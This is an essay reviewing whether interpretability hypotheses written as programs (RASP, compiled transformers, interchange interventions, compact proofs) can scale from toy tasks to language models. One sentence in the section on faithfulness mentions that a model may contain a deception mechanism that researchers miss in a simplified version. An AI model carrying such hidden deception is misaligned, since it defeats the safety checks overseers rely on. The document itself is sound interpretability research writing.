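# Can interpretability hypotheses written as programs scale from toy tasks to language models?

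## What a program-level hypothesis is, and what it would mean for one to scale

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's weights and the numbers that pass through it to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Some of them write program-level hypotheses, which are claims about what a network computes, stated as symbolic programs that they can run and compare with the network. Suppose the program sorts a list by counting how many of the other numbers are smaller than each number. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should hold those counts somewhere, and changing them should change the network's answer in the same way it changes the program's.

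The approach has had most of its success on toy tasks, which are small synthetic problems with a known correct algorithm, such as sorting or bracket matching. Researchers train a small model on only that task. Language models, in contrast, learn from a large, varied body of text, and researchers have no known algorithm to start from. Whether program-level hypotheses can work for language models is an open question, and it needs to be asked separately for programs that describe a whole model and programs that describe only one quantity inside it.

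### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score at each position for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the actual next token gets a high score. To write text, the model picks a token using these scores, appends it and runs again.

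Each position in the network has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and every component adds its output to the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, this additive structure lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from separate components.

The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can read from. The better a key fits the query, the more weight that position gets in the average that the head adds to the current stream. In a language model, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. MLPs transform the information at each position separately.

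A network can also store more features than its residual stream has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. Because of it, a variable in a program may not correspond to any single number in the network.

### RASP and the induction program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Every variable is a sequence as long as the input, and a program builds new sequences out of old ones. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, adding 1 to the positions of "hi" turns 0, 1 into 1, 2. Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. `select` compares a key at every position with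 a query at every position and records where the comparison holds. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions, so selecting the first two entries of 10, 20, 30 gives 15. RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

The program that matters most for language models is induction, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. It takes three lines:

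```
prev  = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match = select(prev, tokens, ==)
next  = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

The line for `prev` stores the previous token at each position. `match` finds positions whose stored token equals the current token, and `next` copies the token found there. Each position reads only from itself and earlier positions. On the input "A B C A", the program runs as follows.

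| Position | Token | Stored previous token | Matching position | Token copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | none | none |
| 2 | B | A | none | none |
| 3 | C | B | none | none |
| 4 | A | C | 2 | B |

At position 4 the current token is A. Position 2 has A stored as its previous token, so the program copies the token at position 2 and outputs B.

Researchers found this mechanism in networks before anyone extracted it as a program. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in small language models that do the same thing. One head copies each token's identity into the next position, and a head in a later layer uses that information to find the token to copy. The rule works for any A and B, so it is not a stored table of which words tend to follow which. The later head needs the earlier head's output, so the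 mechanism needs two layers, and the paper reports that one-layer models do not have it.

Even a program this short involves some choices. On "A B A C A" there are two matches, and the three lines above would average B and C. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of induction in its program library that takes the first match and outputs B. The two versions are different hypotheses, but both output B on "A B C A", so only inputs with more than one match can distinguish them.

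### Compiling a program does not show that training finds it

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. The compiler traces the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an attention or MLP block, assigns the blocks to layers, and writes out the weight matrices. Each variable gets a part of the residual stream that no other variable uses. A program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" compiles to a model with a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which 12 dimensions hold the input.

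A compiled network proves that some setting of the weights carries out the program. Training sets the weights by reducing prediction error, which may produce a different setting. Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that their attention is all-or-nothing and that they contain only the components the program needs.

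A transformer can solve a task without following the program written for it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, at the sizes their RASP programs called for. The best model on each task scored between 96 and 100 percent, but the attention patterns clearly matched the program on only one task, counting how often each token occurs. On sorting, the models did just as well with one layer fewer than the program needs. They seem to have learned a bucket sort, which counts how many times each symbol of a small alphabet appears and works out the order from the counts. When Weiss and colleagues added a training penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns, models on three of the harder tasks, including sorting, scored above 99 percent and appeared to adopt the patterns. So the models could learn the program's solution to sorting, but ordinary training had led them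 to a different one.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, found something similar with a different language and compiler. One task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They wrote a program that passes a running parity bit from each position to the next, and the compiled network was right every time. Transformers trained in the ordinary way, on strings of up to 20 bits, failed on strings with more ones than any training string. A program that counts the ones and looks up whether the total is odd would fail in the same way. This lookup program needs more rules than the running-bit program (31 against 7) but fewer layers, so whether training finds the shortest program depends on whether length is measured in rules or layers.

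A third approach starts from the correct program and lets training change it. Lindner and colleagues took a compiled sorting network and trained a projection that compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions, while penalizing changes to each layer's output. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean identical direction). This was apparently because it encoded each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate dimension for each possible position.

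In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues compile programs into a modified transformer that fills in abstract templates from a single example. They explicitly leave open how trained language models fill in such templates.

### Testing a hypothesis from the inside

So correct outputs are weak evidence for any particular program. Stronger tests change something inside the network and check what happens. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory behind these tests and an example small enough to follow by hand.

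The input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if the shapes are equal in both pairs or in neither, and False otherwise. An obvious program computes whether the shapes in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. Suppose a network solves the task, and the hypothesis is that four of its neurons hold the variable "first pair equal".

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an uninformative value, to see what the component contributes. A researcher could set the four neurons to zero. If the network starts making mistakes, the neurons matter for the task, but the researcher still doesn't know what they hold, because ablation would do the same damage if they held, say, the identity of the first shape.

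An interchange intervention replaces an internal value with the one it takes on another input. Suppose the base input is triangle, triangle; triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. Suppose the source input is square, triangle; triangle, triangle. Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again False. The researcher runs the network on the source, records the four neurons, and then runs it on the base with those neurons set to the recorded values. According to the program, the network now has "unequal" for the first pair from the source and "unequal" for the second pair from the base. It should therefore output True, which neither input produces alone.

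One success means little when there are only two possible answers, because the network and the program could agree by chance. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the two give the same output. Three kinds of shape allow 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, which is enough for a real test. Geiger and colleagues point out that if the base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between outputs, so ordinary agreement is a much less demanding test.

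The score has two limits. Geiger and colleagues built their example network by hand, so they knew which neurons to swap. In a trained network, the researcher has to find what to swap, and it may be spread across many overlapping directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that the result of any intervention is established only for the distribution of inputs the researcher tested. For example, a hypothesis about induction that passes on random repeated tokens may still fail on newspaper articles.

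The same score can serve as a training target. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of small transformers trained to 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy, most of them against programs compiled with Tracr. But when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the InterpBench procedure to 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs. The training recipe may explain some of these failures, but they suggest that even training a network to match a known program can fail.

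### Four sizes of claim

"The network runs this program" can mean at least four things, and induction illustrates all of them.

The largest claim is that a program describes a whole model, which can be true of a network that does only one thing. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy strings without repeated tokens. Decompilation, the recovery of a program from trained weights, produced the induction program plus some handling of start and end markers. A smaller claim is that a program describes one behaviour, such as a language model continuing repeated passages by induction, whatever else it does. A still smaller claim is about one component, for instance that a particular attention head attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token. The smallest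 claim is about one intermediate variable, for example that the residual stream at each position holds the identity of the previous token and that later layers use it.

Confirming a small claim about a model does not confirm a larger one. A model may store and use the previous token at every position, but also rely on grammar, topic and memorised phrases when it continues a repeated passage. A head may follow the induction rule on random tokens but a looser rule on prose. Olsson and colleagues suspect this happens, and give examples in which such heads match words of similar meaning across languages.

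A program-level hypothesis scales if claims of the same scope keep passing their tests as models get larger and their training more varied, with programs that stay short enough to read. Whether hypotheses scale can depend on how much of the model they cover. The people who built the tools don't expect hypotheses about whole models to scale. Weiss and colleagues did not expect any researcher to write a strong language model in RASP, and Lindner and colleagues thought they would "likely never compile fully featured language models". Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. But they find it plausible that a language model contains readable sub-programs for individual tasks, and cite the induction heads already found in real language models.

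The size of the model and the strength of the claim both affect how good the evidence can be. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. For the claim that the heads account for most of this improvement, they rated the evidence strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium but correlational in large models. For the weaker claim that the heads contribute something, they rated the evidence strong and causal in both kinds of small model, but medium in large models.

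### Scaling and usefulness

A program can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe a model's weights. Zhou and colleagues used a restricted form of RASP to predict length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Their models generalized to longer inputs on counting, finding the most frequent token, sorting and copying distinct tokens, all of which have short programs. The models failed to do so on addition, parity and copying with repeated tokens, which have no simple program in the restricted language. Zhou and colleagues then used this idea to improve length generalization on addition by labelling the digit positions and having the model write its answer starting from the last digit, which makes the program shorter. They call their conjecture "phenomenological" and do not claim that the trained weights resemble the compiled ones, although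 behavioural tests on the counting task did fit their program for it.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how the network normalizes its activations, any transformer of the GPT-2 type translates exactly into a program in their dialect of RASP. But the program's length grows exponentially with the network's size, so for anything but a tiny model it is far too long for a person to read.

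## What a program offers that a verbal account or a circuit does not

Suppose a researcher is studying how a language model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researcher finds an attention head that responds to the second "John" and notes that "this head tracks repeated names". This may be true, but it doesn't specify what the model does with the repeated names, or which name it should predict if the sentence contains three names or none. To write a program, the researcher has to specify both. The function below takes the names in the sentence, in order, and returns the name the model should predict next.

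```
def next_name(names):
    for name in names:
        if names.count(name) == 1:
            return name
    return None
```

For John, Mary, John, the function returns Mary. If Tom is at the store too (John, Mary, Tom, John), it still returns Mary, because she is the first of the two names that occur only once. If there are no names, or if every name occurs twice, it returns nothing, so the model should not favour any name.

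Some of these decisions are arbitrary. For example, nothing in the original sentence suggests that the model would prefer Mary to Tom. A precise hypothesis can be wrong in more ways than a vague one because it contains more claims, but those claims also make it worth testing.

### Predictions that can fail

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested almost exactly this hypothesis on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Earlier researchers had described the model's method as finding the names, removing any that occur more than once, and outputting the one that remains. Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" into the sentence, so that both names occurred twice. This method then has no name left to output, and the function above returns nothing. GPT-2 small still chose Mary over John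 with about 89 percent confidence, so the method is at best an incomplete account of what the model does.

This experiment does not refute the verbal account, because the head may well track repeated names in the new sentence too. It is hard to think of a model output that would have counted against the account. Someone could make it testable by filling in the details, but that would mean writing most of a program.

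### Circuits depend on their templates

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour. It is much more specific than a verbal label because it lists which heads pass information to which. But researchers usually find a circuit using prompts that all follow one template, and the circuit's connections can depend on positions in that template.

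The John and Mary circuit shows how this can go wrong. Nainani and colleagues compared the full model with the circuit earlier researchers had found using the original template. They measured the preference for Mary as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names.

| Names in the prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
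| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit does better on the new prompts than the model it is supposed to explain. This is a side effect of testing circuits by replacing everything outside them with average values. In the original template, the second "John" is the only token whose link to the repeated-name heads matters, so the circuit keeps only that link. The new prompts also repeat "Mary", but the circuit has no connection that could carry this information, so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary" almost every time. In the full model, one of the heads involved splits its attention between the two repeated names.

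The five-line function gets the new prompts wrong, but it applies the same rule to every sentence, however many names there are and wherever they appear. Huang and colleagues similarly compare circuits and programs for copying a string without repeated tokens. The pair of tokens that determines the next output can be anywhere in the string, so a circuit has to connect the output to every position, and a longer string needs a new circuit. In a program, a single `aggregate` operation covers all positions at any length.

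Circuits have some advantages over programs. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the same heads, and the connections overlapped with the originals by 92 and 85 percent. The list of heads still applied to prompts where the stated algorithm failed. A circuit also shows where in the network each step happens, which a program does only if the researcher maps its variables to the network's components.

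### Operations and replacements

A circuit can identify which component performs a computation without explaining how. For example, researchers studying small transformers that add two numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, had described the MLP's inputs and outputs in terms of sines and cosines. They had not explained how the MLP turns one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for models that add modulo 59. They found that each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the next set of weights adds up these areas. The total approximates an integral equal to ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency that the model learned. The cosine is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest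 score. Anyone can run this calculation and compare it with the neurons, but they couldn't do that with a verbal account such as "the MLP combines the two numbers".

The researcher also has to decide what counts as agreement between the program and the model, since a program's variables often take a limited set of values while activations vary continuously. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) also treats a modular addition hypothesis as a program. It rounds the values of the program's first component to three decimal places, and coarser rounding would make the test easier to pass.

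Because a program runs, a researcher can also substitute it for the component it explains and see whether the model still works, which can't be done with a verbal label. Researchers have replaced attention heads with Python code, and a related test, causal scrubbing, swaps activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable.

### How an explanation shortens a proof

Programs also make it possible to prove things about a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on very simple transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The models read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

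The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so on the list 60, 58, 20, 3 the head puts about 92 percent of its attention on 60.

There are about 16.8 million possible lists, so running a model on all of them would prove its accuracy. This requires no understanding of the model, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64, and lists of 20 numbers would require more than 10³⁶ cases. Gross and colleagues asked whether their explanation could replace some of this work.

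Their proofs have two parts. One is a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. Where the explanation leaves something out, the calculation gives the unexplained part whatever value would lower the accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation".

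The first shortcut requires only a little understanding of the model. The model's output is a weighted average of what the head copies from each position, plus a contribution that passes directly from the last number to the output. So if the model is right on certain simplified lists, it must be right on the original list. These lists contain only the original's largest number, its last number and at most one other number from it. For 60, 58, 20, 3, they include 60, 58, 58, 3 and 60, 20, 20, 3. The calculation then has to cover at most about 262,000 combinations of three numbers, however long the original lists are.

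The next shortcut uses the fact that attention depends on a number's size. If 60 is the largest number, 20 and 3 both get almost no attention, so the calculation can group all small enough numbers together and use the worst case among them. The proofs that need the least computation also replace the attention calculation with a simplified version and bound the error. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the table shows four of them.

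| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use the cheapest error bounds for attention and the direct path | about 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Beyond that, modest savings in computation make the guarantee much weaker. How much weaker depends partly on how well the explanation fits the model. Among proofs that used the same simplification of attention, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose attention was closer to the simplified version. The copying step was the part of the proof that Gross and colleagues could not shorten much, and they did not fully understand how the weights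 carry it out.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of interpretability, treats this as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. It equates the tightness of the guarantee with accuracy and the shortness of the proof with simplicity, and a better explanation improves the trade-off between them. But the grade also depends on the skill of the person who writes the proof. When Gross and colleagues left out one algebraic trick for bounding sums, the guarantee fell from 70.2 to 34.9 percent, although the explanation was the same.

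### Small errors without structure

The simplified version of attention is very accurate. A single pattern, in which attention grows with the size of the number, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest in the relevant matrix. The rest looks like random noise and seems to do nothing useful.

Proving that the matrix does nothing takes a surprising amount of computation. The matrix is the product of several smaller ones. To save operations, a proof can simplify each of these separately, which leaves a small error in each, and then bound the combined effect. Suppose there are 100 errors, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. But unless the proof can rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 1. In the models studied, this worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error,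 and the resulting guarantee was worthless.

Gross and colleagues think there may often be no short explanation for why such errors fail to build up. This would be a serious problem for language models, where errors can pass through many layers. One could accept a weaker guarantee, such as one that holds for typical errors. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross also mentions checking a random sample of the matrix entries and training the network further to suppress the noise.

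### Compressing the argument, not the source code

In the same interview, Gross says that an explanation should compress the proof rather than the network. The uncompressed proof is the full record of every calculation the network makes on every input.

A longer program can be much more useful than a shorter one if it shows that large groups of inputs behave alike. "Run the model on the input" is a very short program if the weights are already available, and it always agrees with the model, but it saves no work because a researcher still has to check each input separately. If the five-line function were correct, it would work the same way for John and Mary as for Ahmed and Priya, and a proof could treat thousands of pairs of names as one case. Gross goes further with the example of rebuilding a network as a much larger one in which only a few parts are active on any input, which would shorten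 the record of its calculations even though the description of the network gets longer.

A proof's length includes only the time needed to check it, so an explanation can score well even if researchers took months to find it.

### Follow-ups and larger models

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare explanations of networks that took two rearrangements of five objects and predicted the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combined elements of both. They trained 100 networks and wrote proofs of minimum accuracy based on their own explanation and on one of the earlier ones. The proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about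 a third of the time it took to try every input, while those based on the earlier explanation did not guarantee accuracy above zero for any network.

For about half the networks, the new explanation also yielded no guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, for example by lacking some of the neurons it required. The failed proofs had led them to gaps in their understanding. Earlier researchers had tested the rival explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which they knew that explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before, so the interventions had been weak evidence. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may be partly right and the proof too pessimistic.

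All these proofs took a lot of manual work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, which is a network that reconstructs a model's activations at many layers from one shared list of features. If the features did not affect each other, a proof could follow each feature through the model separately, instead of following every input. In practice they do, and each interaction adds error. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30 percent of the total. A training penalty on interactions raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, so some of the error is avoidable.

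Other recent work proves results that hold over small neighbourhoods of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about attention on one input to a bounded set of variations on that input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with provable guarantees, but relies on verification software that still doesn't work well on state-of-the-art models.

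Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied such software to language models, one layer at a time. They studied the sparse networks that researchers train to stand in for parts of a model and then interpret. For GPT-2, they proved limits on how far these stand-ins could differ from the original when words were replaced with synonyms, and found that the differences grew in later layers. Further training reduced the proven limit for one stand-in by about 90 percent, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active features would stay in the top 20. This may not be a fault of the stand-in, since the model's own next-token prediction changed for 21 percent of single-word replacements.

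### A precise program can still be wrong

Another rule for the John and Mary sentence returns the most recent name that differs from the last name mentioned. It gives the same answer as the five-line function on the original sentence, so prompts from that template cannot distinguish the two. It also returns Mary on both altered prompts, where the five-line function fails. But it does not explain why the model's preference for Mary weakens as the sentence mentions her more often.

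Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches the model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations definite enough to run, but running one and checking its outputs tests only behavioural faithfulness.

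The difference matters in practice when inputs change. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of models behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of data but diverged on new ones, such as programming languages absent from the training data, and often did worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the same problem for safety checks, because the original model may contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in a simplified version.

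Compact proofs are a harder test for a program that describes the wrong algorithm, because the calculation uses the network's actual weights. For example, a program that sorts the four numbers and returns the last gives the right answer on every list, so it agrees with Gross and colleagues' models almost all the time. But those models do not sort, so the program would not help shorten the proof.

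## The objection that large models have no short description

Huang and colleagues' exact translation would turn a large model into a program far too long to read. Researchers who write program-level hypotheses hope that a much shorter program can approximate the model closely enough to be useful. Critics doubt that such a program exists for a large language model, or that anyone could find it. The relevant measure is description length, the number of bits it takes to write an explanation down in full.

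### Knowledge takes up space

A language model has to store facts that no rule predicts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that people say "strong tea" but "powerful engine".

Some information provably can't be compressed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. If a model has memorised a random string, any complete description of the model must contain that string in some form, because a person could reproduce the string by following the description.

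*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information transformers can store. Morris and colleagues trained them on random sequences, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. For example, a token drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities carries 10 bits. If a trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, it is 1 bit short of certainty, so it must have stored the other 9. They increased the amount of data until the total stored stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (single weight).

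Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when each synthetic fact appears 1,000 times in training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) follows the method of Morris and colleagues, using random labels and a different family of small transformers, and reports 0.78 bits per parameter. The table applies each rate to a model with 8 billion parameters.

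| Source of the rate | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter | Storage at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | 2 | 2 gigabytes |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.8 gigabytes |

The five-line function for the John and Mary sentence is about 120 characters long, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold 30 million such functions. The 3.6-gigabyte figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, but even the lowest rate gives far more functions than anyone could read.

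These figures are capacities, and a model trained on ordinary text may not fill its capacity with incompressible material. Morris and colleagues found that once the data exceeds what a model can hold, the model starts to generalise and memorises less about individual examples. The regularities it learns may have shorter descriptions. But a model could still have many facts to store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

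### A short program with a large table

The obvious reply is that the facts don't have to be part of the program.

```
def answer(subject, relation):
    return facts[subject, relation]
```

This function stays two lines long however many facts the table holds. A person who understands the function knows, without reading the table, how the model answers this kind of question. English past tenses could work similarly, with a list of irregular verbs and a rule that adds "-ed" to the rest.

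But any network can trivially be described as a lookup table by listing every input with its output, so a researcher who calls part of a network a table has to show that it is separate from the procedure that reads it. The separation is real if the same procedure reads every entry, and if changing an entry changes all the answers that depend on it and no others. For example, if a researcher replaces the stored capital of Australia with the stored capital of Japan, the model should answer "Tokyo" however the question about Australia's capital is worded, and it should still give the correct currency for Australia. If each fact needs its own procedure, those procedures count towards the length of the program.

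Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support the separation in one way. They tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. With 32 experts, a model used 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time, but its capacity for facts was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. So a model can store many more facts without doing much more calculation per token. However, models with no MLPs came close to the same 2 bits per parameter, so the table can evidently be stored outside the MLPs, even though researchers often look for facts in them.

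In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied how language models recall real facts by switching off neurons. A model usually kept getting a fact right until they had switched off many of them. Most of these neurons stood for ideas connected with the fact, so a researcher can still read how the model recalls it. But the entries share neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron pushes the model towards "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Removing this neuron to delete one fact would probably weaken the other. The two-line function is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but it would fail a strict test of whether the entries are separate.

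Usage is probably harder to separate than facts. The preference for "strong tea" is a matter of degree and depends on context, so the program has to weigh many entries against each other. The rule for weighing them could still be short, for instance "add up the scores and pick the highest". But if pairs of entries need their own exceptions, the program gets long quickly, because 1,000 entries form about 500,000 pairs.

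### A short recipe for a complicated function

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand this code in an ordinary course, but nobody understands the trained network nearly as well. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the brain is similar, and that its rules for development and learning may be much simpler than what those rules produce. Perhaps the shortest good description of a trained network is the procedure used to train it.

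This recipe is short only if it leaves out the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of work on vision, calls the dataset the one part of deep learning that is undeniably not compact, and asks whether a description of vision has to include all of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The text used to train a language model usually takes up more space than the model's weights. The recipe reproduces the network but, like the instruction to run the model on the input, doesn't explain how the network handles a particular sentence.

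The importance of the data also suggests why toy tasks have worked so well. A researcher who trains a network to find the largest of four numbers generates the training data with a few lines of code, so a short program for the task exists before training begins. The network may use a different algorithm, but its behaviour at least has a short description, whereas no short program generated the internet text used to train language models.

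Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that trained networks have short descriptions. They say that, for now, people understand the networks best through how they learn, but that this would change with an intermediate language for writing code that constructs powerful networks without training. So far, RASP and its compilers do this only for small tasks such as sorting.

A more hopeful reply, from the review of vision research, is that only some sets of weights perform well, and that these may share properties that can be stated much more briefly than the weights themselves. Gross and colleagues' networks are a small example, since one explanation fitted them all well despite their different weights. Wu and colleagues had less success with their networks, so even on toy tasks the shared properties may leave a lot out.

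### Weather, brains and other complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe a complex system as one with a huge number of parts joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such a system from its smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns when they study language models.

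Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte were enough, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. They quote a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. They accept that a summary can capture a model's main features, but they expect it to lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

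This is a good argument against a one-paragraph account of a whole model, but a description could be much longer than a kilobyte and still much shorter than a terabyte. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines by reading only the parts they need. The argument is also weak against a program for a single behaviour. A model that uses the three-line induction program still needs the rest of its weights for everything else, so the model can be large even though that program is short.

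The weather comparison supports Hendrycks and Hiscott less than it seems to, because meteorologists do use programs. Conventional forecasting code divides the atmosphere into cells and updates the temperature, pressure and wind in each one. These variables summarise an enormous number of molecules, and the forecasts work because the details of individual molecules mostly don't matter. The theory of causal abstraction describes when high-level variables can stand in for low-level ones. Researchers have to test whether a language model has such variables.

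Hendrycks and Hiscott give evidence as well as analogies. They cite, for example, a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much the same overall after entire layers are removed. This suggests that researchers may learn less from single components than from how the components are organised.

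Newer research makes the components look more promising. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread early evidence of superposition and gave up too soon on studying neurons directly. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, examined the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90 percent of these sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, researchers could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by the project's most generous measure. The new percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes, but these choices seem unlikely to explain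 such a large change.

Being able to read each neuron doesn't give us a short description of the model. Qwen3-32B has more than a million MLP neurons, so one sentence about each would fill over a hundred books, and the reader still wouldn't know how the neurons work together. A description of what happens on a single input could be much shorter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at a time. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights a result from that paper for mixture-of-experts models, where removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations increased the prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

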